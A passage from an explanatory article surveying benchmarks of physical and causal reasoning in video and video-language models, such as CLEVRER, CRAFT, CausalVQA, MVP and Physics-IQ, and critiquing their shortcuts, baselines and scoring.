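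But the readout from the estimate had been less well tuned than the readout from the layers. Once Ghorbani tuned both equally well, adding information from a layer to the estimate improved predictions of balance and flight by at most 0.01, on scales where 1 is perfect. The exception was predicting how fast a jumping body falls, where one model's layers added about 0.08 early in the process, an advantage that faded as the estimate improved. So most of the information that seemed to be only in the layers was already in the output. None of the video studies that Ghorbani reviews made this comparison, so it is still an open question whether video generators contain physical information that is missing from their output.

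## Writing questions about causes and counterfactuals

Every clip in Physion comes with the same question about contact. Researchers who write their own questions can also ask what caused an event, or ask counterfactual questions about what would have happened if something had been different. In the best-known benchmark with counterfactual questions, a model can find most of the answers in what the video shows, although such questions seem to require a grasp of causes because the clip never shows the alternative.

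### Four questions about one scene

Suppose a clip shows a yellow cylinder sliding across a table towards a metal sphere. Before the cylinder gets there, a green cube slides in from the side and knocks it off course, and the cylinder hits a purple sphere instead. In a corner, a blue ball bumps a red one. The clip ends with the purple sphere rolling towards the red ball.

| Type | Question | Answer |
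|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | What colour is the object that hits the cylinder? | Green |
| Explanatory | What is responsible for the cylinder hitting the purple sphere? | The cube |
| Predictive | What will happen next? | The purple sphere will hit the red ball |
| Counterfactual | What would have happened without the cube? | The cylinder would have hit the metal sphere |

Yi, Gan and colleagues (2019) built CLEVRER, a benchmark of simulated collisions, to test reasoning about causes. Its four types of question are descriptive, explanatory, predictive and counterfactual.

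Some researchers relate these question types to the "causal ladder" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its rungs are association (what tends to go with what), intervention (what happens if someone acts) and counterfactuals (what would have happened on this occasion if something had been different). The fit is loose, so a question's label is a poor guide to the reasoning it requires. In *Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning*, for example, Tang, Ma and colleagues (2026) put forecasting on the second rung and choosing an action to reach a goal on the third. But forecasting where a ball will roll needs only association, because nobody intervenes, and choosing an action requires reasoning about intervention.

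### How CLEVRER makes a question

Yi and colleagues generated the clips, the questions and the answers automatically:

1. Start with one moving object. Add a second with its position and speed set so that it will hit the first, and keep adding objects this way. Discard the scene if the same two objects collide twice.
2. Simulate seven seconds of motion. Turn the first five into a video and keep the last two for predictive questions.
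3. Record every time an object enters, leaves or collides, and link these events into a graph of causes.
4. Fill in a question template and attach a small program that computes the answer from the record. For "How many spheres are moving when the video ends?", the program takes all the objects, keeps the spheres, keeps those still moving in the last frame and counts them.
5. Choose among the possible questions so that each answer comes up about equally often.

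For a counterfactual question, the program uses a list of the events that would happen with the object removed.

The graph in step 3 simplifies causation by treating a collision as a cause of the next event that involves the same object. Anything further back along the chain also counts as "responsible". If the blue ball had brushed the cylinder early on without changing the cylinder's course, the ball would still share responsibility for everything the cylinder hit afterwards, although removing the ball would have made no difference. CLEVRER's explanatory questions are therefore about what came earlier in a chain of contacts, which usually, but not always, affected the outcome.

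CLEVRER has 20,000 clips and 305,280 questions. About 72% of the questions are descriptive, and 37,253 (12%) are counterfactual. Each non-descriptive question has up to four options, any number of which can be correct. A model judges each option separately and gets credit for the question only if it judges all of them correctly. If a model is right on 80% of options and its errors are independent, it gets only 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of four-option questions right.

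The 2019 scores are now mainly of historical interest. The table gives the percentage of whole questions answered correctly.

| | Descriptive | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29.2 | 8.1 | 25.5 | 10.3 |
| Text-only model | 34.7 | 13.6 | 23.2 | 3.1 |
| MAC (V+), best of the standard models on counterfactuals | 86.4 | 22.3 | 42.9 | 25.1 |
| NS-DR, with a learned physics simulator | 88.1 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 42.2 |

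NS-DR finds the objects in the video, translates the question into a program and predicts the motion with a learned simulator. To answer a counterfactual question about removing an object, it deletes that object and runs the simulator again. This is the reasoning such questions are meant to require, but NS-DR still got most of them wrong. Yi and colleagues attribute this to errors in its longer predictions. So a model with a low score may be using the right method but carrying it out inaccurately.

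### CRAFT and CATER

Ates, Atesoglu and colleagues (2020) used simpler pictures but more complicated events in *CRAFT*, a benchmark with about 58,000 questions on 10,000 clips of two-dimensional scenes with ramps, platforms and baskets. They also simulated each clip with each object removed in turn, and used the results to answer the counterfactual questions. Some questions require several of these simulations, such as whether a small grey circle would enter the basket if *any* of the other objects were missing.

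CRAFT also has questions about causing, enabling and preventing. They draw on a theory from linguistics about how people use such verbs, and the answers depend on comparing the clip with a rerun. Suppose the question is whether a cube affects a ball's getting into a basket:

| | Was the ball moving at the start? | Ball gets in with the cube | Ball gets in without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cube causes it | No | Yes | No |
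| The cube enables it | Yes | Yes | No |
| The cube prevents it | Yes | No | Yes |

The first column stands in for whether the ball was "trying" to reach the basket. It makes the difference between causing and enabling easy to compute, but it may also allow a shortcut. A model that detects that the ball was stationary at the start can answer "no" to any question about enabling without assessing the cube's effect.

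Ates and colleagues found in early trials that people did badly on some counterfactual questions, because a tiny change in a scene can lead to a very different outcome. They therefore randomly nudged the objects in each scene and dropped every question whose answer changed. In the final test, people got 83% of counterfactual questions right and 71% of questions about causing, enabling and preventing.

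The models of the time did much worse, and the video didn't seem to help them on scenes with unfamiliar layouts. A text-only model got 56.2% of the counterfactual questions right, while the best model with video got 55.1%. A benchmark needs a blind baseline, the score of a model that receives the question but no video, because without one, 55% might have looked like a modest ability to reason about collisions.

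Another text-only model, BERT-D, received a written list of the events in the original clip, such as which objects collided and which entered the basket. It had no information about the reruns, but it got 79.3% of the counterfactual questions right, close to the human score. It may have learned from its training questions how removing an object usually changes a scene. A simpler possibility is that many questions ask about events that removing the object would not have changed.

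CATER (Girdhar and Ramanan, 2019) has no written questions and no counterfactuals. Melnik and colleagues classify its tasks as purely descriptive. Two of them involve identifying which actions occur in a clip and in what order. The third resembles the shell game, in which a ball is under one of several cups. A small gold object called the snitch moves around a table with other objects, and a cone can cover it and carry it along. A larger cone can then cover the first. The task is to identify which of 36 squares the snitch is in at the end. The benchmark has 5,500 clips for this task and another 5,500 with a moving camera.

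The best model in 2019 found the right square in 60.2% of clips, compared with 2.8% for guessing. Some of those correct answers may not have required following hidden objects. Girdhar and Ramanan found that a model that averaged its answers over the clip was most confident and correct when the snitch hardly moved. A model that processed the clip in order also did well when the snitch moved, as long as it moved early in the clip.

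An obvious shortcut is to name the square where the snitch was last visible, which is correct whenever the cone covering it doesn't move. Girdhar and Ramanan did not test this. Their closest test was a standard object tracker, which followed the snitch from its starting position and got 33.9% right, but it often drifted off once the snitch was covered. A fairer test would report separate scores for clips in which the cone moved after covering the snitch and clips in which it did not.

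### When the video already gives the answer

The scene with the yellow cylinder shows how a counterfactual question can fail to test counterfactual reasoning. A model asked which events would happen without the green cube could ignore that condition, report what happens in the video, and still answer correctly.

| Option | Happens in the video | Happens without the cube | Reporting the video gives |
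|---|---|---|---|
| The blue ball hits the red ball | Yes | Yes | The right answer |
| The blue ball hits the metal sphere | No | No | The right answer |
| The cylinder hits the purple sphere | Yes | No | The wrong answer |
| The cylinder hits the metal sphere | No | Yes | The wrong answer |

Only the last two options test whether the model can work out what the cube changed. Options like the first two are easy to produce by accident, because removing an object affects only the events that depended on it.

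*Beyond Perceptual Shortcuts* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that only some of the answer options in CLEVRER's counterfactual questions require counterfactual reasoning. In one clip, a green cube keeps a yellow cylinder from hitting a metal sphere. To predict that the cylinder and sphere would collide without the cube, a model has to work out where the cylinder would have gone. Another option for the same question is that a purple sphere and the metal sphere would collide. They never touch in the video, and removing the cube doesn't change that, so a model can reject this option just by watching.

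The team classified 13,674 of the 18,473 counterfactual questions in the training set, or 74.0%, as answerable by observation. The exact share is uncertain because the paper's supplement gives a count of 12,191, which would be 66.0%, and the sorting rule printed there has a flaw. Under that rule, an option is easy if its event appears in the record of the original video. For the question "Which event would happen?", this works for correct options but gets incorrect ones backwards. The collision between the purple sphere and the metal sphere isn't in the record, so that option would be classified as hard, although the team rightly treats it as easy. The team's code may differ from the printed rule. Even at 66%, most of CLEVRER's counterfactual questions would require no counterfactual reasoning.

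This also affects models trained on CLEVRER. Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a three-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL on 1,000 of the counterfactual questions. The model produced eight answers to each question, and the training made the better ones more likely. Its accuracy on hard options then fell from 73.9% to 63.1%, while its accuracy on easy ones held steady or rose.

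In the paper's main comparison, this kind of training raised the model's score on whole counterfactual questions from 44.7% to 64.9%. Anyone who saw only that score would conclude that the model had become much better at counterfactual reasoning. The split probably arose because the model was rewarded so often for reporting what happened in the video that it learned to rely on doing so.

The fall on hard options is too large to be sampling noise, because the test had 1,224 of them. But it depends on whether the team sorted the incorrect options properly, and another training run might give a different figure. Wu and colleagues also report that the problem mainly affects small models.

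To discourage the shortcut, they first train a second model to rely on it, using easy questions with the condition deleted. For example, "Which event will happen if the cylinder is removed?" becomes "Which event will happen?". They then train the main model to answer correctly and to differ from the shortcut model. The main model scored 79.1%, about 14 points more than with ordinary training.

It is less clear that avoiding the shortcut caused the improvement. When the team instead trained the main model to stay close to the shortcut model, it still scored 74.3% on CLEVRER, so about two-thirds of the gain appeared without training the model to avoid the shortcut. A score on the hard options alone would be much better evidence.

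Designers could also check a benchmark by deleting the condition from its questions. If a model gets the same score on the shortened questions, they aren't testing its counterfactual reasoning. With a simulator, designers can check more exactly by comparing the records of the original scene and the rerun, then keeping only the answer options that are true in one and false in the other.

### Questions about real video

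*CausalVQA* moves the same kinds of question to real video filmed from a person's own viewpoint. Foss, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *CausalVQA*, started with 298 videos of people playing basketball and football, climbing, cooking and repairing bicycles. No simulator could supply questions or answers, so people and models wrote and filtered them in stages:

1. Sixteen annotators wrote 3,764 questions with answers and marked the part of the video that each question needed.
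2. A video-language model suggested wrong answers that mentioned things visible in the clip. A language model, Llama 3.1, then made them more varied and removed words from the questions that hinted at the answer.
3. Llama reworded the wrong answers and shuffled the order to make a second version of each question.
4. Llama tried to answer both versions without the video. The team removed the questions it got right both times, about 39% of the total.
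5. Reviewers checked what was left for mistakes, which removed another 53%.
6. About 15 new people answered each version. The team removed the 14% of items on which their most common answer did not match the intended one.

The final test has 793 questions, fewer than one in four of the original set. Each question has five options and appears in two versions, and Meta keeps the answers private. A model gets credit only if it answers both versions correctly, which guessing would achieve 4% of the time. The two versions word the question differently but use the same video, whereas a minimal pair asks the same question about two nearly identical videos with different correct answers.

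The table gives the scores from June 2025 in percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best of the six models tested. The blind model is Qwen2.5-72B, which received only the text.

| Type | What it asks | Questions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Blind model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | What the clip shows | 288 | 76.04 | 25.00 | 90.63 |
| Anticipation | What is likely to happen next | 208 | 45.19 | 18.75 | 83.54 |
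| Planning | Which steps lead to a goal, or why someone takes one | 141 | 68.76 | 28.37 | 83.99 |
| Counterfactual | What could have happened if something had been different | 89 | 49.45 | 34.83 | 76.57 |
| Hypothetical | What else could happen in such a situation | 67 | 52.23 | 25.37 | 75.92 |
| All | | 793 | 61.66 | 25.09 | 84.78 |

These scores are weak evidence of how well the models of late 2026 perform, and Gemini was also tested with its reasoning mode off and only ten frames per clip.

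Even for 2025, the table overstates the gap between Gemini and people. Gemini had to get both versions of a question right, but no person saw more than one. When Foss and colleagues scored the versions separately, Gemini got 71.63%, which cuts the gap from 23 points to 13. The last filtering step also raised the human score by removing the questions on which most people disagreed with the intended answer.

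The blind model did best on counterfactual questions, answering about a third correctly. Foss and colleagues suggest two reasons why some questions were still guessable after filtering. Qwen can guess some answers that Llama can't, and the human reviewers may have put hints back in when they later edited the questions.

Many questions also don't depend on motion. People who saw only the last frame of a clip still got 71.83% right overall and 69.19% on the counterfactual questions, about seven points less than with the whole clip. One question labelled counterfactual asks whether a player would have another ball available if the first one got away. The correct answer is that there is another ball on the blue floor, near the wall. Viewers can answer by spotting that ball, with very little reasoning about causes. A person wrote this question by hand, but it has the same problem as CLEVRER.

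The text-only filter may make such questions more common. If a cook lets go of a full glass, a language model can guess what happens next without the video, so the filter tends to remove the question even though it is about cause and effect. A question about where the spare ball is will survive because it can only be answered from the video. The filter is still worth using, but the questions it keeps may not need causal reasoning.

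### What simulated and real footage can support

CRAFT determines the answer to a counterfactual question by removing the object from the simulation and running the scene again. Real footage, such as a clip of a basketball game, can't be rerun this way. The recorded answer in CausalVQA is therefore one annotator's judgement, which reviewers and most of the later participants shared.

A correct answer about real footage therefore shows that a model agrees with people about what would have happened. People can reliably predict what happens to a dropped egg, but they may be wrong about a ball bouncing among several players. They did badly on CRAFT's unstable scenes and on some of Physion's clips. If the annotator was right about a hard case like the ball and most people were wrong, the last step of CausalVQA's filtering would have removed the question. So CausalVQA can show that a model falls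 short of people, but it is badly suited to showing that a model does better than them.

Counterfactual questions about real-world video can also leave the change unspecified. Unlike "without the cube," which describes one definite change to a scene, "if the player had moved differently" covers many possible movements with different results, and the question writer has to have one of them in mind.

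The simulated benchmarks have definite answers but cover a very narrow range of situations. All of CLEVRER's objects are rigid, the same size and on a flat table. A model that trains on 10,000 such clips can learn how those objects behave without learning anything about eggs or basketballs. Even a new layout can lower scores. On CRAFT's counterfactual questions, the best video model scored 61.4% on familiar layouts and 54.9% on new ones. A high score on the hard options in a simulated benchmark is good evidence that a model can work out the effect of removing an object in that simulator, but much weaker evidence that it can do so in a real kitchen.

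For each of the 3,062 questions in CausalPhys, a benchmark by Tang and colleagues, experts drew a graph of which objects, properties and events affect which others. The tested model has to explain its answer, and a second model checks how many of the graph's links appear in the explanation. This can catch a right answer with a wrong explanation. But the graph records what experts believe about the scene, and a model's written explanation may not reflect how it arrived at the answer.

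For simple events, researchers could approximate a recorded answer by filming a scene many times with an object in place and many times without it. No two takes would match exactly, so this would work only where nearly every take of each version ends the same way. Ates and colleagues applied a similar standard to their simulated scenes by dropping every question whose answer changed after a small nudge.

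## Keeping the question and changing the video

CausalVQA's text-only filter can miss clues that a model that guesses better would find. Minimal pairs make such clues useless by asking the same question about two nearly identical videos that have different correct answers.

Suppose a hand pushes a cup to the right in one clip and to the left in another, and the question for both is "Which way does the cup move?" If the wording makes "right" the more likely guess, a model that ignores the videos answers "right" both times and gets one of them wrong. A model's pair accuracy is the share of pairs for which it answers correctly on both clips.

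The designer doesn't need to know what the clues are. Let *q* be the probability that a model without the video answers "right". It gets the pair correct only if it answers "right" for the first clip and "left" for the second, which happens with probability *q*(1 − *q*) if its two guesses are independent. That is at most 25%, and it is 0 for a model that always gives the same answer. But the options have to stay in the same order. If they were swapped between the clips, a model that always picked the first option would get about half of all pairs correct.

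### The MVP benchmark

Krojer, Komeili and colleagues (2025), in *A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs*, applied this idea to 55,000 multiple-choice questions. The benchmark's dataset card, *Minimal Video Pairs*, lists nine sources:

| Subject | Sources |
|---|---|
| People handling objects | Perception Test, Something-Something-v2 |
| Robots handling objects | Language Table |
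| Intuitive physics and collisions | IntPhys, InfLevel, GRASP, CLEVRER |
| Order of events | STAR, Vinoground |

In the automatically paired real footage, two clips of people pushing cups can also differ in the hands, the table and the lighting. Only one of the four groups is mainly about physics, so the total score also depends on how well a model recognises actions and their order.

In 2025, people got 92.9% of pairs right and the best open model got 40.2%. The highest score of 2026 appears to be 58.1%, which *V-JEPA-LM* (Kim, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports for two models that connect a V-JEPA encoder to a language model. The paper's comparison covers Meta's own results and open models with up to about eight billion parameters, so it doesn't show how the largest closed models would do.

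| | Pair accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| People | 92.9 |
| V-JEPA-LM, 4B and 8B | 58.1 |
| PLM-8B | 49.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 with Llama 3.1 | 44.5 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 with Llama 3.1 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 41.8 |
| Best open model in the 2025 MVP paper | 40.2 |
| Random guessing | 25.0 |
| Gemma 4, larger and smaller versions | 16.5 and 8.1 |

A text-only model can score at most 25% under this design, but a model that sees a single frame may score higher. If the cup ends up on the right of the table in one clip and on the left in the other, the last frame may be enough to answer the question. A paired benchmark therefore needs a single-frame baseline too.

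### What a pair score means

Pair accuracy looks low next to ordinary accuracy because it is a stricter measure. Call the share of pairs with both answers right *a* and the share with exactly one right *b*. Accuracy on single items is then

*p* = *a* + *b*/2

For a given *p*, pair accuracy is highest when the model never gets just one member of a pair right, so *b* is 0 and *a* equals *p*. It is lowest when the wrong answers are spread over as many pairs as possible, which gives *a* = 2*p* − 1, or 0 if *p* is below 50%. If the model's errors on the two members are independent and all items are equally hard, *a* = *p*².

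Working backwards from the MVP scores gives a range for accuracy on single items:

| | Pair accuracy | Lowest possible | If errors are independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best open model, 2025 | 40.2 | 40.2 | 63.4 | 70.1 |
| V-JEPA-LM, 2026 | 58.1 | 58.1 | 76.2 | 79.1 |
| People | 92.9 | 92.9 | 96.4 | 96.5 |

A score of 40.2% on pairs corresponds to about 63% on single items, where guessing would give 50%. It is harder to tell how many pairs the model could actually solve, because that depends on how it answered the rest. If it guessed at random on those, it solved only about 20% of the pairs, and guessing supplied the other 20 points. If it gave both clips in those pairs the same answer, it solved the full 40%.

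Real errors are often far from independent. Kim and colleagues made a test by playing a short central stretch of a clip and then the whole clip, or the reverse, with the same number of frames for each part. The motion speeds up halfway through if the short stretch comes first and slows down if it comes second. With three options, guessing gets 33.3% of single items right and both items right in 11.1% of pairs.

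| Model | Single items | Single-item accuracy squared | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 36.9 | 13.6 | 1.1 |
| PLM-8B | 49.2 | 24.2 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51.9 | 26.9 | 21.7 |
| V-JEPA-LM, 4B | 96.7 | 93.5 | 93.3 |

Qwen3-VL-4B did slightly better than chance on single items but got only 2 of the 180 pairs right, where guessing would have got about 20. It must usually have given the same answer for both orders, which the single-item score doesn't show.

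The matched clips in Physion++ produce a similar gap. *PhysMind* reports that its own system got 59.64% of single trials right but only 27.09% of pairs. GPT-5.5 got 22.4% of pairs right, slightly below the random baseline.

A pair accuracy well below chance, like Gemma 4's on MVP, means that the model keeps giving the same answer to both videos in a pair. It is a poor measure of how often the model is right on single items. *The Flip Test* (2026) found the same pattern in 11 video generators. Each had to continue two nearly identical starting frames that should lead to opposite outcomes. On simulated tasks, no generator got more than 5.3% of pairs right. Across all the generators, 89% of the simulated pairs that could be clearly judged had the same outcome in both videos.

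### Where the 58% came from

Kim and colleagues designed their training data on the same principle as a minimal pair. They reversed, mirrored, sped up or otherwise altered public clips so that the alteration determined the correct answer to a question. For example, a clip of someone opening a rice cooker shows them closing it when played backwards. These questions made up about 6% of the training examples.

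The motivation was that information about speed was getting lost between the encoder and the answer. A simple readout of V-JEPA's frozen representations identified the faster of two playbacks 87% of the time. A video-language model built on the same encoder and trained on ordinary captions and questions performed at chance, and gave a clip and its re-timed version the same answer 89% of the time. When its training included the altered clips, it got 92.8% right.

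That is good evidence that a model can fail a question even when its encoder's output contains the answer. But this explains only a little of the MVP score. The team trained four versions of the two-billion-parameter model, using either V-JEPA or SigLIP, an encoder that processes each frame separately. The table gives their pair accuracy on MVP.

| Encoder | Captions and questions only | With altered clips added |
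|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 48.2 | 53.1 |
| V-JEPA | 51.7 | 54.6 |

The best other open model of this size, Qwen3-VL-2B, scored 32.3%. About 16 points of V-JEPA-LM's 22-point lead were already present with SigLIP and no altered clips, so they must come from the rest of the recipe. That includes the training mixture, which contained the training portions of at least five of MVP's nine sources. Kim and colleagues matched video identifiers and found no MVP video in the training data, so the model had not memorised the clips. But it had trained on the same kinds of footage, and the models it outscored may have trained on less of it.

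### Clues that differ between the clips

Wu and colleagues write in their survey of video models that minimal pairs block solutions that rely only on appearance. This holds for features the two clips share. If both show a kitchen, a model can't use the kitchen to work out which answer goes with which clip. But pairing doesn't remove a low-level difference that happens to track the answer, such as the rendering noise in MVP's IntPhys clips, and a model that detects this difference can use it to get both clips right.

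Punzo and colleagues' attentive readout scored 95.0% on MVP pairs, which suggests that such clues could matter. It beat the 92.9% that people got on the original task, even though it only classified clips as plausible or not, without processing any question. The two tasks aren't equivalent, and V-JEPA may well represent much of the relevant physics, but pair accuracy can't show whether the readout relied on that physics or on a clue such as a flicker.

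A model can exploit a visual clue only if it has learned which answer the clue indicates. A model that has never trained on labelled clips of this kind would gain little from a faint flicker, so its pair accuracy is better evidence of physical understanding than that of a model trained on clips from the same sources.

### Altering the laws of the scene

Minimal pairs test whether a model's answer follows the video, but not whether the model will accept what the video shows when it conflicts with ordinary experience. Zhang, Cheng and Peng (2026) tested this in *InfiniteWorld* with simulated scenes in which they altered the direction of gravity, its strength, the friction of surfaces, the bounciness of objects or the drag of the air, or pushed moving objects sideways. In one clip, each bounce of an object is 1.69 times as high as the one before.

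The benchmark has 15,229 questions about 3,382 videos, and about a third of the questions concern scenes with normal physics. They cover five tasks:

- naming the law that differs, if any
- estimating a quantity, such as the ratio of two bounce heights
- comparing an object's height at two moments
- comparing the motion with what would happen on Earth
- deciding whether a third clip follows the same altered physics as two others

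The models receive each question in five settings, with the wording and the correct answer unchanged. One has only the text. The others add 12 frames per clip, either in order or shuffled, from either the plain simulator video or a version that a Cosmos model has redrawn using the depth of the scene. Three differences summarise the results:

Visual gain = simulator frames in order − text only

Order effect = simulator frames in order − simulator frames shuffled

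Rendering gap = simulator frames in order − redrawn frames in order

The table gives scores in percent for four of the models.

| Model | Text only | Simulator, in order | Simulator, shuffled | Redrawn, in order | Redrawn, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.65 | 55.90 | 43.75 | 47.84 | 40.94 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.41 | 47.54 | 45.35 | 42.68 | 42.50 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.48 | 43.15 | 41.41 | 40.61 | 40.10 |
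| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30.93 | 27.68 | 27.26 | 29.55 | 29.32 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, gained 19 points from the video frames and lost 12 of them when the frames were shuffled. Most of its gain therefore depended on the order of events. Qwen3-VL-32B gained 14 points and lost only two when the frames were shuffled, so it must have relied mainly on what the frames show in any order.

Some of that is legitimate, since an object stuck to the ceiling is good evidence of inverted gravity in any frame. But the scene layouts also vary with the altered law. For instance, scenes with altered bounciness include staircases, and scenes with altered gravity include levitating objects. A model trained on InfiniteWorld could learn to identify the altered law from the layout. The tested models were not trained on it, though a staircase might still suggest bouncing.

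The rendering gap is harder to interpret. Sol scored eight points lower on the redrawn videos, either because it processes their visual style less accurately or because the redrawing removed information needed to answer the question.

A model's visual gain can be negative even if the video didn't mislead it. Qwen2.5-VL-3B did worse with frames largely because it gave answers that the scoring program couldn't use. Its score on the three-clip task fell from 50% to under 3%.

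Two of the five tasks reveal little about whether a model understands physics. Zhang and colleagues looked for rules that answer a question from its text alone. Always answering "at about the same height" scores 47.1% on the height comparisons, and giving fixed numbers scores 58.4% on the estimates. With the frames in order, Sol scored 46.5% and 51.6%. The team chose these rules after looking at the correct answers, so comparing them with Sol is unfair, but their scores show how predictable the answers are. The height questions are also about moments such as 0.69 and 1.19 seconds, but the frames have no timestamps and usually don't show those moments, so a model could follow the motion correctly and still answer wrong.

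### Answering as if on Earth

The task of naming the altered law shows most clearly how models handle unfamiliar physics. Each question offers three laws and the option "None – the physics matches normal Earth physics". Choosing "none" for an altered clip is an Earth-normal error, which one would expect from a model that relies on what usually happens.

Zhang and colleagues report the error rate for six models. The fourth column, calculated from their totals, shows how often each model correctly chose "none" for normal clips. All figures are rounded percentages.

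| Model | "None" for altered clips, text only | "None" for altered clips, with frames | "None" for normal clips, with frames | Right law for altered clips, with frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 95 | 64 | 91 | 21 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28 | 35 | 63 | 31 |
| Gemma4-12B | 39 | 33 | 36 | 26 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54 | 21 | 32 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 | 10 | 37 | 59 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3 | 5 | 14 | 53 |

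Qwen3.8-27B's results are consistent with a bias toward familiar physics. It recognised normal clips 91% of the time, but also called almost two-thirds of the altered clips normal. The model often repeated its answer after the options had moved, so the preference wasn't for a particular position in the list.

Sol's error rate is much lower, at 10%, but it also found something wrong with almost two-thirds of the *normal* clips. Sol and Qwen3.8-27B both chose "none" about 27 percentage points more often for normal clips than for altered ones. By that measure they told the two kinds of clip apart about equally well, and differed mainly in which answer they favoured. Luna hardly ever chose "none". The question may discourage that answer, because it asks which aspect of physics "behaves differently from normal Earth physics", which implies that one does.

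A low rate of Earth-normal errors is therefore weak evidence that a model has adapted to what the video shows. Interpreting that rate also requires the model's accuracy on normal clips, just as evaluating a surprise detector requires both its misses and its false alarms.

Sol is better at naming the law. When it correctly flagged a clip as altered, it picked the right law about 66% of the time, compared with about 59% for Qwen3.8-27B, which flagged far fewer clips. Guessing among the three laws would be right 33% of the time. Sol could write up to 16,000 tokens per answer and the Qwen models only 256, so some of its lead may come from having more room to reason.

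Sol recognised the kind of change more easily than its size. In the three-clip task, it accepted 86% of the clips that matched the other two and rejected 86% of the normal ones. It correctly rejected only 32% of the clips in which the same law was altered by a different amount. The 11-month-olds who watched cylinders hit a toy bug came closer than Sol to showing that they could recognise the size of a change.

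*QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark, asked models for numerical answers on more than 3,300 combinations of video and text. It also concluded that the models relied more on memorised facts about the world than on the video and text they were given.

### What, when and where

A model can also give the right answer for the wrong part of a video. The word "pour" in a question already suggests most of the event, so a correct description doesn't show that the model found the pouring. *Grounding Video Reasoning in Physical Signals* (Osmanli, Cheng and Gong, 2026) therefore requires each answer to include a description of the event, its start and end times, and a box around where it happens.

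The benchmark has 1,560 clips of people handling objects, cooking and assembling things, and of traffic at roundabouts. The events involve gravity, fluids, collisions, deformation, friction or changes of state. The time score is the overlap between the model's interval and the correct one, divided by the total time the two cover. If the event lasts from second 2 to second 6 and the model answers 4 to 8, they share two seconds out of six, which gives 0.33. The box score is calculated the same way, using areas.

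Each clip comes in four versions: the original, one with the frames shuffled, one in blurred greyscale, and one with half the frames replaced by black. The correct answer is the same for all four. This makes sense for the black frames, which leave the timing intact, but it is odd for shuffling, which scatters the moments of the event through the clip. A model that located those moments accurately after shuffling would lose points, while one that always guessed "somewhere in the middle" would lose none. A steady "when" score after shuffling is therefore not a sign of robustness, though a fall is still a sign that the model was using the order of the frames.

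The ten models scored lowest on the "where" part throughout. When a model scored better on a damaged video than on the original, it had usually done badly on the original, so these gains look more like noise or lucky guesses than skill. Models did best overall when the question described the event in physical terms. Osmanli and colleagues suggest that some models depend on the cues in such wording.

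The weakness in locating events is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Another program, GroundingDINO, drew the reference boxes, and the team checked only about 120 records by hand. The difficult cases were clips where hands and objects overlap or where several cars could be part of the same event.

The combined score also needs care. With each part measured from 0 to 1, it is

−⅓ [log(1 − what) + log(1 − when) + log(1 − where)]

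plus a tiny constant inside each logarithm to avoid taking the log of zero. Osmanli and colleagues describe this as high only when all three parts are strong, but the formula doesn't work that way. A model with 0.9 for "what" and 0 for the other two gets 0.77, while a model with 0.5 for each gets 0.69. The first model can name events and has no idea when or where they happen, which is the failure the benchmark was built to expose. The three separate scores are much more useful than their combination.

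## Judging the physics of generated video

Most tests so far use clips that the model being tested didn't make, so the designer knows which answer is right. A video generator makes its own clip, and there is rarely a single right answer to compare it with. If a tennis ball rolls into a rubber duck, the duck might tip over, spin or slide, any of which could be physically acceptable.

Realistic visuals can also hide physical errors. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues describe a video of a burning match entering water, generated by Runway Gen 3. The video is photorealistic, but a candle appears from nowhere and lights.

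Researchers have tried comparing generated videos with real recordings and having people or AI models rate the generated videos. They have also tried measuring the likelihood a generator assigns to a given clip, which doesn't require generating a video.

### Filming the answer

Motamed and colleagues built Physics-IQ by filming 66 experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. Of these, 38 test solid mechanics, 15 fluids, 8 optics, 3 heat and 2 magnetism. Three fixed cameras filmed each experiment twice, which gave 396 eight-second clips. A generator gets the first three seconds of a clip, usually with a text description, and produces the next five. If it can't take video, it gets the last frame of those three seconds instead of the footage.

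A program marks the pixels where something is moving in the real and the generated video. Three of the four measures compare these marks. Each divides the area marked in both videos by the area marked in either, so 1 is a perfect match.

| Measure | What has to match | Two real takes |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial overlap | Where anything moves during the clip | 0.678 |
| Spatiotemporal overlap | Where something moves in each frame | 0.535 |
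| Weighted spatial overlap | Where things move, and for how much of the time | 0.577 |
| Pixel error | The colour of every pixel (0 is perfect) | 0.002 |

The last column sets the ceiling. Even real experiments don't repeat exactly, so the benchmark scores the second take as if a model had generated it and calls the result 100%:

Score = ⅓ (sum of the three overlaps, each divided by its two-take value) − (pixel error − two-take pixel error)

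This ceiling is probably too high. *What One Sample Cannot See* (Li and Wang, 2026) points out that for 14 of the 66 experiments, the two takes from the centre camera are the same file, so they match perfectly. Across the other 52, the movement in the two takes overlapped by about 0.44 on average, compared with about 0.6 in the official ceiling, which covers all three cameras. A model that matched reality as well as a true second take would therefore score less than 100%.

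### Realism and physical accuracy

Of the eight systems that Motamed and colleagues tested, Google's VideoPoet had the best physics score, 29.5%, and OpenAI's original Sora had the worst, 10.0%. These models date from about 2024, so the scores are out of date, but the study's other main finding, that the most realistic generator had the worst physics score, is still widely cited. To measure realism, the team showed Gemini 1.5 Pro a real and a generated video of the same experiment and asked which was generated. Gemini picked correctly 55.6% of the time for Sora, close to chance, and at least 74.8% of the time for every other model.

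Across the eight models, realism and physics had a correlation of −0.46, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.249). The team concludes that realism does not imply physical understanding. That seems right, and Sora is a good example. But eight models are too few to show that the two are unrelated, and without Sora the correlation is about +0.2. Sora also lost points for cutting to new camera angles, which is a failure to follow instructions rather than a mistake about physics.

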